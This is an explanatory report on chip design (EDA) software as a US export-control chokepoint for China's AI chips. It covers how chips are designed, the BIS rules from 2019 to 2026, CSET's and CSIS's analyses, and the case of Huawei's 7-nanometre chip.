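# Think tank arguments about chip design software as a chokepoint for China's AI chips

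## Chip design software and the US rules on selling it to China

Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to design a chip and check it before a factory makes it. Nearly every advanced chip is designed with it, including the processors that train and run AI models, and three companies under US jurisdiction sell most of it. Since 2019, analysts at American institutes, including the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), have argued over whether the United States could slow China's design of AI chips by withholding the software. They call such a lever a chokepoint, a term CSET uses for an input that is necessary for advanced chips and that only the United States and its allies produce. Their arguments depend on what the software does for a chip designer and how much of the trade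 US law already restricts.

### How engineers design an AI chip

An AI chip begins as a specification. Architects decide how many multiplication units the chip should have, how much memory should sit beside them, how fast data must arrive from outside and how much power the chip can draw. Before any circuit exists, they simulate the planned chip in software running typical workloads, mostly the multiplication of large matrices, to find where the units would sit idle waiting for data.

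In logic design, engineers turn the specification into an exact description of the chip's behaviour. They write it in a hardware description language such as Verilog, at a level of detail known as register transfer level (RTL). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, had to define these stages to regulate the software. Its August 2022 rule, *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies*, describes RTL as a model of signals and logical operations down to the individual flip-flop, a device that stores a single bit. Designers rarely write all the RTL code themselves. They license core IP, reusable blocks such as memory controllers, often from the same companies that sell the design software. Simulators then run the code to show how the chip would behave.

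The next step is synthesis, in which a program translates the RTL into a list of standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits of a few transistors each, and the connections between them. The program can make an adder small and slow or large and fast, and it makes millions of such choices to meet the target speed within the power budget. Modern chips have too many transistors for engineers to do this work by hand. Intel's 4004 processor of 1971 had about 2,300, few enough for people to draw. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion, which would take an engineer more than 2,500 years to place at one per second, day and night.

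Designing a chip by hand would take more than patience, because the design choices affect one another. During physical layout, the software gives every cell a position on the silicon and every connection a path through many layers of metal. It also builds the clock tree, the wiring that delivers the chip's timing signal to all flip-flops at nearly the same instant. If one block moves, some wires grow longer, their signals arrive later, and a calculation elsewhere on the chip may not finish in time. So the software repeatedly places cells, routes wires and measures the results until everything fits. It then produces a GDSII file, which describes the geometry of the layout. The foundry uses this file to make photomasks, the stencils for printing the circuit.

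Engineers verify the design throughout this process. Simulators can test only a sample of a chip's possible inputs. A circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers, for example, has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, or roughly 3.4 × 10^38. Formal verification tools therefore prove mathematically that the synthesised circuit behaves as the RTL does for every input, and timing tools add up the delays along each path. An error that these checks miss can delay the chip by months and require a new set of masks, because transistors cannot be changed after manufacture.

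In the final checks, one program measures the width and spacing of the shapes on every layer against the fab's rules. Another reconstructs the circuit from the drawn shapes and compares it with the circuit the engineers intended. Others recalculate speed and power from the actual lengths of the wires. The fab accepts the file for production once the design has passed.

### The process design kit

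All the later steps depend on data that only the fab has. The fab supplies this data as a process design kit (PDK), which describes one manufacturing process at one node, or generation of manufacturing technology. In *The EDA Chokepoint Dilemma* (2022), Jan-Peter Kleinhans, a technology analyst at a Berlin think tank, describes the kits as design rules and physical characteristics that foundries give software suppliers to build into their tools. A design is always specific to one process at one fab, so an engineer cannot take a layout for one foundry's 5-nanometre process to a rival and have it made there.

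Without the kit, the synthesis program has no data on how fast the cells are, the router lacks the minimum distance between two wires, and the final checks have no rules to check against. Engineers could still draw a design, but no fab could make it.

Updates matter for much the same reason. Fabs revise their design kits as they tune a process, and a new node can introduce types of design rules that older software can't handle. The vendor has to adapt its software and test it with the foundry. A designer with an old copy can therefore keep working at the nodes it supports, but can't move to new ones. How much harm a cutoff does depends on how fast the fabs available to Chinese designers advance, and they are advancing more slowly than Taiwan's.

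### The vendors

Synopsys and Cadence Design Systems are American companies. The third large vendor, Siemens EDA, was called Mentor Graphics until the German group Siemens bought it in 2017 and later renamed it. It still operates from the United States, so US export law can reach its products. Kleinhans put the three firms' share of world revenue above 75 percent in 2022 and described them as the only companies whose software covers the entire design flow for all types of chip. But the flow has more than 40 steps, and designers regularly combine tools from several suppliers. A small firm can survive by specialising in one step, such as simulation, or one type of chip, such as analogue.

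China has also developed its own chip design software industry, whose best-known company is Empyrean, of Beijing. In July 2025 Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks, judged that Chinese alternatives such as Empyrean had not matched the American companies Synopsys and Cadence.

### The Huawei measures, 2019 and 2020

Most ordinary EDA software falls under the export classification 3D991, which by default carries only light controls, so a civilian chip designer in China can normally buy it without a US licence. The US has restricted sales by making exceptions to that default, sometimes for particular customers, sometimes for particular technologies, and once for all of China.

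The US uses the Entity List to restrict exports to particular customers. Once BIS lists an organisation, exports to it need a licence, which BIS often refuses. In May 2019, BIS listed Huawei, China's largest telecommunications company and a designer of AI chips, together with its chip design arm, HiSilicon. Synopsys then needed a licence to sell Huawei a layout program that it could still sell to unlisted Chinese designers without one.

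The list binds sellers, and a buyer can try to evade it by purchasing through a third party. Kharon reported in 2021 that buyers of American design software included a branch of the People's Liberation Army and the arms maker NORINCO, and that such customers bought through the vendors' approved partners or through shell companies.

The listing by itself also did not stop Huawei from using software it already had and sending the finished design to a foundry in Taiwan. BIS blocked this in 2020 with the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with American software, technology or equipment. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a law firm's note on a later use of the rule, describes a typical case in which a foundry that makes chips for certain listed companies needs a BIS licence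 to send them the chips, even if neither the foundry nor the customer is American.

From May 2020, the version for Huawei covered designs that Huawei had produced with American software, and chips that foreign foundries made to Huawei's designs on American equipment. In August 2020, BIS extended it to other companies' chips if they were products of the specified American software or technology and Huawei was the buyer or another party to the deal. Nearly all commercial chips met the first condition, because few designers work without American tools.

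US law thus allowed Washington to block sales of design software and to claim legal authority over chips made using it. The second power places obligations on the foundry, not the software vendors. It would lose force if chip designers and fabs learned to work without American products, however BIS wrote its rules.

### Gate-all-around transistors, August 2022

The next restriction singled out one technology, the gate-all-around transistor. A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on a gate controls whether current flows through a channel. Most advanced chips at the time used FinFET transistors, in which the gate touches the channel on three sides. A gate-all-around transistor's gate surrounds the channel, which gives better control over the current and lets the transistor shrink further. BIS called this approach key to nodes of 3 nanometres and below.

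The rule appeared on 15 August 2022 and created a new classification, 3D006, which took effect on 14 October. It covers software "specially designed" for developing chips with any gate-all-around structure, if the software is also specially designed to carry a design from RTL to GDSII or to optimise power or timing. Exporters need a licence to send this software to China and a range of other destinations, with or without a process design kit. The rule followed a December 2021 agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that coordinate their export controls, so it had more international backing than the Huawei rules.

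The rule's weak point is the phrase "specially designed". Vendors sell programs in modules, and much of the code works for both older and newer transistors. BIS, which calls EDA software ECAD (electronic computer-aided design), conceded that the requirement "can be difficult to ascertain in specific ECAD software" and invited the industry to explain which features matter. In a joint response, the three big vendors asked BIS to state how the test applies to software also used for chips without gate-all-around transistors, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Semiconductor Companies Seek Clarity on New BIS ECAD Software Control* (2022).

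The control had little immediate effect on AI chips. The leading AI processors of 2022 used FinFETs, as did the most advanced chips that Chinese fabs could make, and the tools for designing those chips stayed on sale. The control restricted only the tools for a future generation. In October 2022 BIS issued a separate and much larger package of chip controls, whose effect on design software is disputed.

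### Advanced chips made in China, December 2024

In December 2024, BIS added terms on design software that apply more directly to the AI chips China makes for itself. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), effective 2 December, requires a licence for design software when the exporter knows it will be used to design an "advanced-node" chip for production in China or another country under a US arms embargo. For logic chips, which do the calculating, advanced-node means roughly 16 nanometres and below. The codified text, *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, sets a presumption of denial for applications involving China, with some exceptions, including case-by-case review where a foreign product that needs no licence does the same job.

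In the rule itself, BIS presented the paragraph as a clarification of existing law, but its press release, *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), listed it under new controls. The difference matters for determining what the October 2022 package had already forbidden.

Whether the paragraph applies depends first on where the chip will be made. A Chinese company designing a 7-nanometre chip falls under it if the fab is in Shanghai but not if the fab is in Taiwan, though other rules may stop the Taiwanese foundry from making or delivering the chip. The rest depends on the vendor's knowledge, which in US export law includes having reason to know. A vendor that helps a customer set up its tools for a particular fab's design kit will usually have learned where the chip will be made, while one that sells general-purpose licences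 through a distributor may not have.

In the same rule, BIS gave licence keys, the codes that unlock software or renew the right to use it, the same classification as the programs they unlock. If a company is added to the Entity List mid-subscription, the vendor needs an export licence to send the next key, even though the software is already on the customer's machines. Designers commonly rent EDA software for fixed terms, so a listing can affect tools already delivered once their current keys expire.

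The package also added new classifications. Blank Rome (2024), a law firm, summarised two of them, 3D992 and 3D993, as covering certain design software. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* described the design software in 3D992 as tools for advanced packaging, which joins several chips in one housing. AI processors depend on advanced packaging because it puts fast memory right beside the logic.

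### The letters of May 2025 and their withdrawal

In late May 2025 BIS imposed much broader restrictions, which lasted about six weeks. It sent letters to the three big vendors rather than publishing a rule, using a procedure that lets it inform a single company of an extra licence requirement. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* reports, from Cadence's public filing, that the company needed a licence to supply software under 3D991, or the related technology under 3E991, whenever a party to the transaction was in China or was a Chinese military end user anywhere. The stated reason was an unacceptable risk of military use or diversion.

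The requirement applied to every node and transistor type, so it covered Chinese firms designing simple washing machine controllers as well as those designing AI chips. Such letters had usually named particular customers, and the law firm called it novel to treat a whole country as the risk. The new letters bound only the companies that received them, so other American suppliers of design software could keep selling. Customers in China could keep running copies they had already installed, but the vendors could not send updates or patches or provide other services. Because chip designers depend on design kits, the effect would have grown with every new process if the requirement had lasted.

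The restrictions ended at the start of July. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies* (2025) quoted Cadence, which had received a letter dated 23 May, as saying that the requirements "were rescinded effective immediately". Synopsys, which had received its letter on 29 May, gave a similar account, and Reuters reported that the restrictions on Siemens were also lifted. Kirkland & Ellis had interpreted the letters as part of the bargaining with China over rare earth minerals and had predicted that they might be withdrawn if relations improved.

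### The rules in December 2026

The withdrawal restored the default and the earlier exceptions. BIS's latest chip rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, deals mainly with data centres and exports of finished AI chips, and its summary lists no change to the terms on design software. The rule still affects designers indirectly. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that foundries now have fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer is not a restricted AI processor.

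Whether a Chinese company can buy American design software therefore depends on who it is, what chip it wants to build and where the chip will be made. Huawei needs a licence for any of this software. A civilian company that is not on the US Entity List can buy ordinary tools without a licence to design a 28-nanometre chip. If it plans to have a 7-nanometre AI processor made in China, a vendor that knows this must apply for a licence and can expect a refusal. If it wants to have a FinFET chip made in Taiwan, it can still buy the software, and the harder question is whether the foundry may deliver the chip.

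## CSET's supply chain studies and where they rank design software among possible controls

In January 2021, when Huawei was the main target of US restrictions on design software, CSET published two papers on chip supply chains that share a lead author and a definition of a chokepoint. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021) mapped which countries could make what and left recommendations to its companion papers. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) recommended how the United States and its allies should use their position. Khan ranked a ban on selling American design software to Chinese chip designers below controls on factory equipment and materials.

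### How the authors measured national strength

Khan and colleagues divided the industry into segments and estimated, mostly from 2019 revenues, how much each one adds to the value of the world's chips. They put that year's chip sales at $444.5 billion and design software sales at $6.8 billion, or 1.5 percent of the total. Factory equipment accounted for 14.9 percent.

They then assigned each segment's revenue to countries based on where the selling company was headquartered, so an American company's engineers in Shanghai count towards the US share, a weakness the authors acknowledged. They also rated American and Chinese capabilities in each segment on a four-step scale, from minimal to internationally competitive. These ratings are judgements backed by notes on individual companies, and readers can't recalculate them from the revenue figures.

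A segment counted as a chokepoint for China only if CSET also rated China's own capability in it as low or worse. Design software qualified, as did core IP, some chemicals and many kinds of factory equipment. CSET considered equipment the most severe chokepoint.

According to a note in both papers, some chokepoints are more robust than others, and the best are "tangible and difficult to steal or copy", expensive, dependent on engineers' unwritten know-how, and made by few suppliers. A lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon, meets all these criteria. Design software comes from few suppliers and takes great expertise to write, but a customer can copy it. In a 2022 paper for IGCC, a University of California research institute, Kleinhans similarly described the perfect chokepoint as an indispensable product from very few companies in a market that is hard to enter. His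 model example was also a lithography machine, the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) type that only the Dutch company ASML makes. His description does not mention copying, the biggest difference between software and machines.

### The figures for design software

Khan and colleagues put the American share of the world market for design software at 96 percent, the Japanese share at 3 percent and the Chinese share at 0.5 percent, or about $34 million. They recorded no European share.

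The 96 percent figure is adjusted from a 2020 presentation by Walden Rhines of Mentor Graphics, who left out China. CSET estimated China's share from a journal's report that Chinese vendors earned $50 million, then scaled down the other countries' shares to make room for it. Fifty million dollars would be 0.7 percent of a $6.8 billion market, which doesn't match CSET's estimate, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The difference hardly matters, since both figures put the Chinese share below 1 percent.

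CSET's decision to count Mentor as American, although its parent was Siemens of Germany, matters more. Mentor had 15.3 percent of the market, behind Synopsys with 36.5 and Cadence with 24.7. Counting it as German would have lowered the US share to about 81 percent and raised Europe's from zero to about 15. CSET treated the core IP company Arm the same way, crediting its sales to Britain although SoftBank of Japan owned it, so the rule was at least consistent.

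The rule also makes sense for a study of export controls, because US law applied to Mentor's products regardless of who owned the company. It is less useful for judging how long the United States could keep its position. Khan warned that badly designed controls give companies a reason to move operations to countries without such controls, and a German-owned vendor could probably do that more easily than Synopsys.

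Khan saw a practical advantage in American dominance of design software. For each chokepoint, he listed the smallest group of countries that would have to act together to control it. He listed only the United States for design software, the Netherlands for EUV machines, and the Netherlands and Japan for the previous generation of lithography machines.

A high share of revenue matters mainly if Chinese tools can't do the same job, and Khan and colleagues judged that they couldn't. Only American vendors sold tools for the whole design flow of a leading-edge chip. Empyrean could cover the full flow for certain analogue and mixed-signal chips, and had a niche in chips for flat-panel displays, where Samsung was a customer. Most other Chinese tools handled a few steps each and didn't support nodes of 14 nanometres and below.

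The gap in staff was just as wide, with about 300 engineers at Chinese vendors and more than 5,000 at Synopsys. These numbers come partly from *Why Chinese EDA tools lag behind* (2019), a TechNode column by Stewart Randall, a consultant to Western technology firms in East Asia. Randall wrote that engineers designed all of China's "self-made" chips with foreign tools. About 1,200 more engineers worked on design software in China for foreign companies. Chinese start-ups could recruit them, and several had already hired executives and technologists from the leading American companies.

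Khan and colleagues attributed much of the Chinese vendors' difficulty to the fabs. Intel, Samsung and TSMC share the details of a new manufacturing process with the top American vendors while they are still developing it. Chinese vendors may get the data later, incomplete or without enough support, so even one with excellent programmers could lack the measurements its software needs. Khan and colleagues argued that as long as the fabs kept to this practice, Chinese vendors could neither support designs at the leading nodes nor compete with the Americans.

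Beijing had not made the software a priority either. According to Khan, fabs received 65 percent of an early round of state subsidies, and chip designers received 17 percent. Equipment and materials together received 8 percent, and design software received less than that. He concluded that China would probably keep relying on foreign design software even if its other plans succeeded.

### Khan's order of controls

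Khan recommended that the United States and its allies first slow China's construction of advanced fabs, mainly by withholding equipment and materials. If that failed or proved politically impossible, he recommended that they consider slowing Chinese chip design. If either effort succeeded, China would depend on imported chips, and the allies could then deny advanced chips to the Chinese military and other users of concern while still selling to civilian buyers.

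He had two reasons for starting with the fabs. In 2021 Chinese companies could design chips at 7 nanometres but manufacture them only at 14, so manufacturing was already weaker than design. China would also be harder to manage if it had advanced fabs and weak designers, because its fabs could make chips to foreign designs and the allies would have to police exports of those designs as well as exports of finished chips.

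Design software appears at each stage of the sequence. To restrict Chinese fabs, Khan proposed that Washington stop American vendors from supporting their advanced nodes (Option 3). Vendors could no longer accept those fabs' process design kits, and Khan wrote that without software adapted to them, "these fabs are unusable". This is legally difficult because export controls restrict what leaves the United States, and here the Chinese fab sends data to the American vendor and may receive nothing in return. Khan thought the government might need other legal powers. Under this proposal, vendors could still sell to Chinese designers who had their chips made in Taiwan.

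Khan called denying the software to Chinese chip designers (Option 4A) "a backup option to be applied narrowly". He suggested denying only tools for state-of-the-art nodes with features for complex or security-relevant chips, such as those built to train AI models, or denying tools only to customers who design such chips. Chinese offices of American and allied chip companies could keep their access if they obeyed the rules. Revenue figures in his notes suggest how narrow the control could be. Chinese designers earned about 60 percent of their revenue from chips at 45 nanometres and below, about 25 percent at 16 and below, and only about 5 percent at 7 and below.

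Khan did see benefits in the idea. Chinese fabs depend on orders from Chinese designers, so weaker designers would mean less work for the fabs. American and allied chip companies could pick up some of the lost business, and Chinese alternatives to American processor architectures would develop more slowly.

Khan also proposed that the United States, Taiwan and South Korea deny China's own EDA software firms the design kits for their most advanced nodes, roughly 10 nanometres and below (Option 5). The leading fabs already gave those firms late or incomplete data, so the control would largely make an existing business practice a legal requirement. He considered it less risky than cutting off chip designers, because Intel, TSMC and Samsung would lose little by giving up partnerships with such a small industry.

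The last option involving design software, Option 6B, concerns finished chips. Washington could extend the foreign direct product rule, which it had already applied to Huawei, to other Chinese customers of the world's advanced fabs. Khan took TSMC's compliance in the Huawei case as proof that the method worked. But he explained that it worked because no advanced fab could run without American equipment for the foreseeable future. The software added a second legal basis for control that Washington already had through the equipment. He would have preferred governments with advanced fabs to control chip exports themselves, since a rule that reaches into other countries is hard to enforce and burdens allies. Still, he called the rule the simplest and most powerful tool available for monitoring and controlling AI chips.

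### Lost revenue and pirated copies

One of Khan's two reasons for holding back the ban on sales to designers was that it would harm American vendors. But Cadence got 10 percent of its revenue from China, while the equipment maker Applied Materials got 29 percent, so reliance on Chinese revenue can't explain why he would restrict equipment first.

Khan argued that equipment makers would recover the sales they lost in China, because global demand for chips depends little on where fabs are located. If China can't build a fab, companies elsewhere will eventually build the same capacity and buy the same machines. His calculations assumed two years of depressed revenue for equipment makers. Software vendors can't count on a similar recovery, because a Chinese company that can't design its own chip may settle for a general-purpose one. A single general-purpose design can sell in the millions, while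 a specialised design sells in the thousands, so the industry would complete fewer designs each year and need less software.

His other reason was piracy. Vendors usually install the software on the customer's own network, where people can copy it. Khan described piracy as rampant in China, particularly for chips made there, and expected export controls to encourage more of it. He conceded that a ban might not affect tools that vendors had already delivered.

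He replied that foreign fabs might turn away designs made with pirated tools because of the legal risk, and that vendors could run their software in US data centres so that customers never hold a copy. Randall (2019), in *China's design tools conundrum*, supports the first point for large companies. Randall wrote that many purely domestic firms he spoke to used pirated tools somewhere in their design flow, but that listed companies and international ones such as Huawei couldn't get away with it because the vendors' lawyers would pursue them.

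However, Khan meant the ban on designers for a world in which controls on equipment and materials had failed and China had its own advanced fabs. A designer with pirated software could then take its chip to a Chinese fab, which has much less to fear from an American lawsuit. Foreign fabs' refusal to make such chips would protect the ban only for designs that Chinese fabs still couldn't make.

Vendors have firmer control over software run in data centres, since they can close a customer's account. But moving the software there would protect only future versions, and Khan suggested that the government encourage the move rather than require it. Chinese companies would also have to store unreleased designs on American servers, and those most worried about a cutoff would have the most reason to refuse. Kharon later reported purchases through shell companies, so piracy is not the only way the software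 leaks.

### One AI chip at two foundries

Suppose that in 2021 a Chinese company uses American software to design a chip for training AI models. It first plans to have the chip made at 14 nanometres by SMIC, China's most advanced foundry. But SMIC's output at that node was only 6,000 wafers a month, about 0.2 percent of the world's capacity for logic chips at 16 nanometres and below. So the company prepares a second version for TSMC to make at 7 nanometres. Huawei had used TSMC for its Ascend 910, which Khan and colleagues considered competitive with the leading AI chips.

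| Control | Version for SMIC | Version for TSMC |
|---|---|---|
| Stop US vendors from supporting Chinese fabs' advanced nodes (Option 3) | The tools lack SMIC's process data, so the company can't finish a layout that SMIC could make | No effect |
| Deny US software to Chinese chip designers (Option 4A) | The company gets no new tools or updates, but an old or pirated copy may be enough | The company gets no new tools or updates, and TSMC may refuse a design made with a pirated copy |
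| Keep foreign fabs' design kits from Chinese software vendors (Option 5) | No effect | No effect while the company has US tools, but it can't switch to Chinese ones |
| Require a licence for chips made abroad with US software or equipment (Option 6B) | Little effect on a chip that never leaves China | TSMC can't deliver the chips without a licence |

The effect on SMIC would depend on whether American vendors had already adapted their tools to its 14-nanometre process. If they had, the installed versions would keep working, and the control would stop support only for SMIC's later nodes.

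Denying software to the designer is the only one of these measures that directly affects both the SMIC and TSMC versions of the chip, which explains much of its appeal. But Washington could also obstruct both versions by stopping software vendors from supporting SMIC and requiring a licence for TSMC's deliveries. That combination targets fabs, which nobody can copy, and lets vendors keep selling to the many Chinese companies that design older or less sensitive chips. Khan pointed out in a note that controls on equipment alone would not affect the TSMC version.

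US policy later adopted parts of several of Khan's ideas, but not in the order he proposed. The December 2024 rule restricts sales to chip designers based on where their chips will be made, and the May 2025 letters went far beyond the narrow backup Khan had described. *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, criticised that episode and the reversals over Nvidia's chips, saying it was unclear whether the government wanted leverage in negotiations, revenue or a lasting lead over China. Khan's sequence requires the government to know which of these it wants, because each step depends on whether the previous one has slowed China down.

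### From market share to delay

The American share of 96 percent is good evidence that Chinese designers had almost nowhere else to buy, but it doesn't reliably indicate how long they would need to replace the software they lost.

Revenue understates how much design software is used, because pirated copies and tools that a company writes for itself bring in nothing. With piracy counted, Chinese designers relied on American tools even more than the sales figures suggest. TechNode reported in 2019 that Huawei was developing its own tools and had disclosed little about them. According to Khan and colleagues, more than 85 percent of the major Chinese chip designers used Empyrean's tools for circuit simulation or for optimising designs, in a year when all Chinese vendors together had less than 1 percent of the market.

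A total for the whole market also doesn't show which design steps Chinese vendors can support. The $6.8 billion includes services and tools for designing printed circuit boards, which have no bearing on whether a company can lay out an AI processor. A designer needs a working tool for every step, so Chinese vendors could match the Americans at most steps and still leave their customers without a tool for one of them. They could also have a small share of sales and be close to supplying the last missing tool.

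Khan estimated that China would need at least a decade to develop commercial EUV lithography machines and might never succeed. ASML itself took ten years to get from its first sale of an EUV machine to mass production. Neither paper gives a comparable estimate for design software, so neither supports a claim that withholding it would set Chinese AI chips back by a particular number of years.

The mapping paper's more useful clues are the number of engineers and the fabs' practice of sharing data with American vendors first. Both can change, and a ban would give China a reason to change them. Khan expected Beijing to respond to controls with larger subsidies, more recruitment from foreign companies and possibly more hacking. The 2019 figures are also out of date, and CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* describes a slow decline in the American share since then.

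Cost and performance may be better measures of the harm than delay. Randall (2025), in *China's EDA tool restrictions*, thought a sudden cutoff would be a huge issue for China but that Chinese companies could well find workarounds, as they had with equipment. He expected those workarounds never to reach the leading edge or offer the lowest cost. On that view, a Chinese AI chip might still arrive on time but cost more to develop and perform worse than one designed with American tools.

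## Gregory Allen's reading of the October 2022 rules, checked against known cases

Khan had recommended a ban on design software only as a backup, in case controls on factory equipment failed. BIS issued a large package of chip controls on 7 October 2022. Gregory Allen, who ran an AI governance project at CSIS, concluded in its paper *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* that same month that Washington had imposed the software ban and the equipment controls at once.

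Allen described four linked controls. The first stopped sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. The second denied Chinese companies the American software to design such chips themselves, and the third denied them the equipment to manufacture the chips. The fourth withheld the parts Chinese toolmakers would need to build that equipment.

Allen thought the second control was necessary because the first, a ban on chip sales, could backfire. Nvidia made an estimated 95 percent of AI chip sales in China, which left Chinese designers without the customers they needed to improve their products. In September 2022, when only the restrictions on Nvidia and its rival AMD were public, critics had objected that Washington was handing those customers to Chinese competitors. Allen found the reasoning sound, but he thought it applied only to a sales ban without other controls.

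As Khan had conceded, a ban on software may not affect copies that designers already have. Allen argued that the October 2022 rules addressed this by restricting foundries. Under the foreign direct product rule, no foundry anywhere could make high-end AI chips for a Chinese designer without a US licence, and one that tried would risk losing its American equipment. The designer could finish its layout but would have nobody outside China to manufacture it. For 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, the restriction covered all chips. Allen expected this to put the chip designers among them out of business, just as similar rules had driven Huawei's HiSilicon from the market for several years.

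He also saw gaps. Cambricon, one of China's most capable AI chip designers, was not on the Entity List, although its customers included blacklisted suppliers of military supercomputers. Allen wanted every Chinese AI chip designer listed, and BIS added Cambricon that December. But a Chinese company can replace one shell company with another in days or weeks, and Allen doubted that BIS had the staff or money to keep up.

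The most important gap, which Allen thought the package had closed, was that a Chinese company could design its chip with older, pirated software and have it made in China on older manufacturing technology. He called this route complicated, expensive and risky, and noted that Huawei was already planning something like it. He expected the equipment controls to block it because advanced fabs depend on American suppliers for spare parts and on-site engineers. Without them, he thought, SMIC might have to slow or halt its advanced production. He expected the control on parts to keep Chinese toolmakers from replacing those suppliers.

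### What the October 2022 rule changed for software buyers

Allen wrote that Washington had "blocked China from using the best chip design software" for high-end chips. In CSIS's *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls*, his colleague Matthew Reynolds also described the latest rounds of controls as aimed at design software and equipment. Reynolds's wording is easier to defend because the August 2022 rule on gate-all-around transistors did restrict design software.

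The October rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), supports only part of Allen's claim. It created four export classifications. Three cover hardware, and the fourth covers software for developing or producing computers and related equipment, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS imposes significant new export controls on China regarding semiconductors and supercomputers* (2022). BIS also began to require a licence for software associated specifically with the restricted AI chips. But general-purpose layout and simulation programs stayed under the lightly controlled classification 3D991. The 28 listed organisations needed a licence to buy these programs, but, as Allen acknowledged, they had needed one since BIS listed them between 2015 and 2021.

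The rule also includes 3D991 among the classes of American software and technology that can bring a foreign-made chip under US law. If a Chinese company uses a 3D991 program to design an AI chip above the performance threshold, a Taiwanese foundry needs a licence to send the finished chips to China. Before that, the company itself needs a licence to send the chip's production data out of China. BIS advised recipients abroad to check for that licence, since US law forbids them to work with data exported without one. It justified the requirement by pointing to Chinese-designed chips that had ended up supporting the military.

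In November 2022, an unlisted civilian company could ordinarily buy American software without a licence and use it to design a powerful AI chip, but it needed a licence to send the design to TSMC.

Two other provisions, one of them on supercomputers, could affect the sale of the software itself. The other required a licence for any item that the seller knew would be used to develop or produce chips "at" an advanced fab in China. That clearly covered software for SMIC's own engineers. It less clearly covered software for an independent company designing a chip for SMIC to make, which may be why BIS spelled out that case in December 2024. Even if the provision covered both, the restriction depended on what the vendor knew about the chip's destination.

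The letters of May 2025 support the narrower reading. BIS used them to require licences for 3D991 software throughout China, which would have been largely redundant if the 2022 rule already required them. Unlisted civilian firms could therefore buy most American design tools until then. The main exceptions were tools for gate-all-around chips and, by December 2024 at the latest, sales where the vendor knew a Chinese fab would make an advanced chip. Allen was right about foreign foundries and listed companies, but he overstated the limits on what other Chinese designers could buy.

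### Huawei's 7-nanometre chip

Less than a year later, Huawei appeared to have taken the route Allen thought the controls would close. On 29 August 2023 it launched the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor that HiSilicon designed and SMIC made. Allen examined the chip that October in CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*.

US rules had barred American vendors from renewing Huawei's software licences or sending it updates since 2020. Industry officials told CSIS that Huawei had most likely designed the chip with pirated American tools. Allen doubted that Huawei had used its own tools. It had announced software for 14-nanometre design only in March 2023, nobody outside the company had verified it, and a 7-nanometre version could hardly have been ready in time. The case for piracy rests on unnamed sources and on ruling out one alternative. Allen offered no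 physical or documentary evidence from the design itself.

He saw no significant erosion in HiSilicon's skill. The processor was at least as good as the best Western phone chips of the 7-nanometre generation, and HiSilicon had put the 5G modem on the same piece of silicon, which Apple did not expect to do for another three years. However, Huawei had already designed a 7-nanometre chip in 2018 with legally licensed software, so in 2023 it was returning to a node that its engineers and older tools could already handle. The phone is good evidence that a cutoff did not stop Huawei at that node, but much weaker evidence about newer ones. It also does not show how much extra time or money the design took.

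The equipment controls had not worked as Allen expected either, partly because SMIC was further ahead than he had thought. In 2022 he wrote that SMIC had reached mass production at 14 nanometres only that year. In the later report he dated commercial production at that node to 2019 and found that SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips by July 2022. It had bought most of the necessary machines before the October controls, and fabs can sometimes reuse more than 90 percent of their 14-nanometre equipment at the next node. Dutch and Japanese suppliers also kept selling until their governments' controls took effect in the summer of 2023. Fuller (2023), in *Tech War or Phony War?*, blamed Washington more, calling its licensing of equipment after October 2022 "surprisingly loose".

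In late 2023, Allen told The Wire China, a news magazine, that SMIC's progress challenged the assumption that its fabs would close or shrink without American spare parts. He thought the worst policy was to keep threatening China's chip industry while selling it the means to become independent.

SMIC's work for Huawei also showed a limit of the foundry mechanism. Allen thought the production seemed to violate the foreign direct product rule, which also applies to deliveries within China. But the rule deters foundries mainly by threatening their supply of American equipment, and the US government was already trying to cut off SMIC's advanced fabs. Allen similarly argued that the Chinese memory maker YMTC had little incentive to obey US law because it was under a blanket export ban.

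### How Huawei might have obtained the tools

In *Holes In the Chip Design Software Export Controls*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Richardson and Aarne agreed with Allen that Huawei had used American software to design the same chip. They considered three explanations for how Huawei got the software: piracy, gaps in the rules and purchases through intermediaries. They thought piracy was the least likely.

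Drawing on four Chinese writers, Richardson and Aarne estimated that foundries update their process design kits about once a month. Because foundries generally support only the latest version, a foundry that cares about piracy would notice a customer without a current licence. Like Randall, they thought that an international company such as Huawei would risk a lawsuit. But a foundry's checks matter less at SMIC, which was already making chips for Huawei in apparent violation of US rules. Richardson and Aarne did not rule out that a company with Huawei's resources could pirate the tools anyway.

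The second explanation is that Huawei was still using software it had bought legally. Richardson and Aarne found conflicting accounts of how long software contracts last: one source gave one year and another gave three. They also reported a rumour that Huawei had signed a contract for several years just before the 2022 controls. That timing is odd because vendors had needed a licence to sell to Huawei since May 2019. A three-year contract signed just before that requirement began would have expired in spring 2022. It might have covered part of the design work, though Huawei would have lost updates in 2020.

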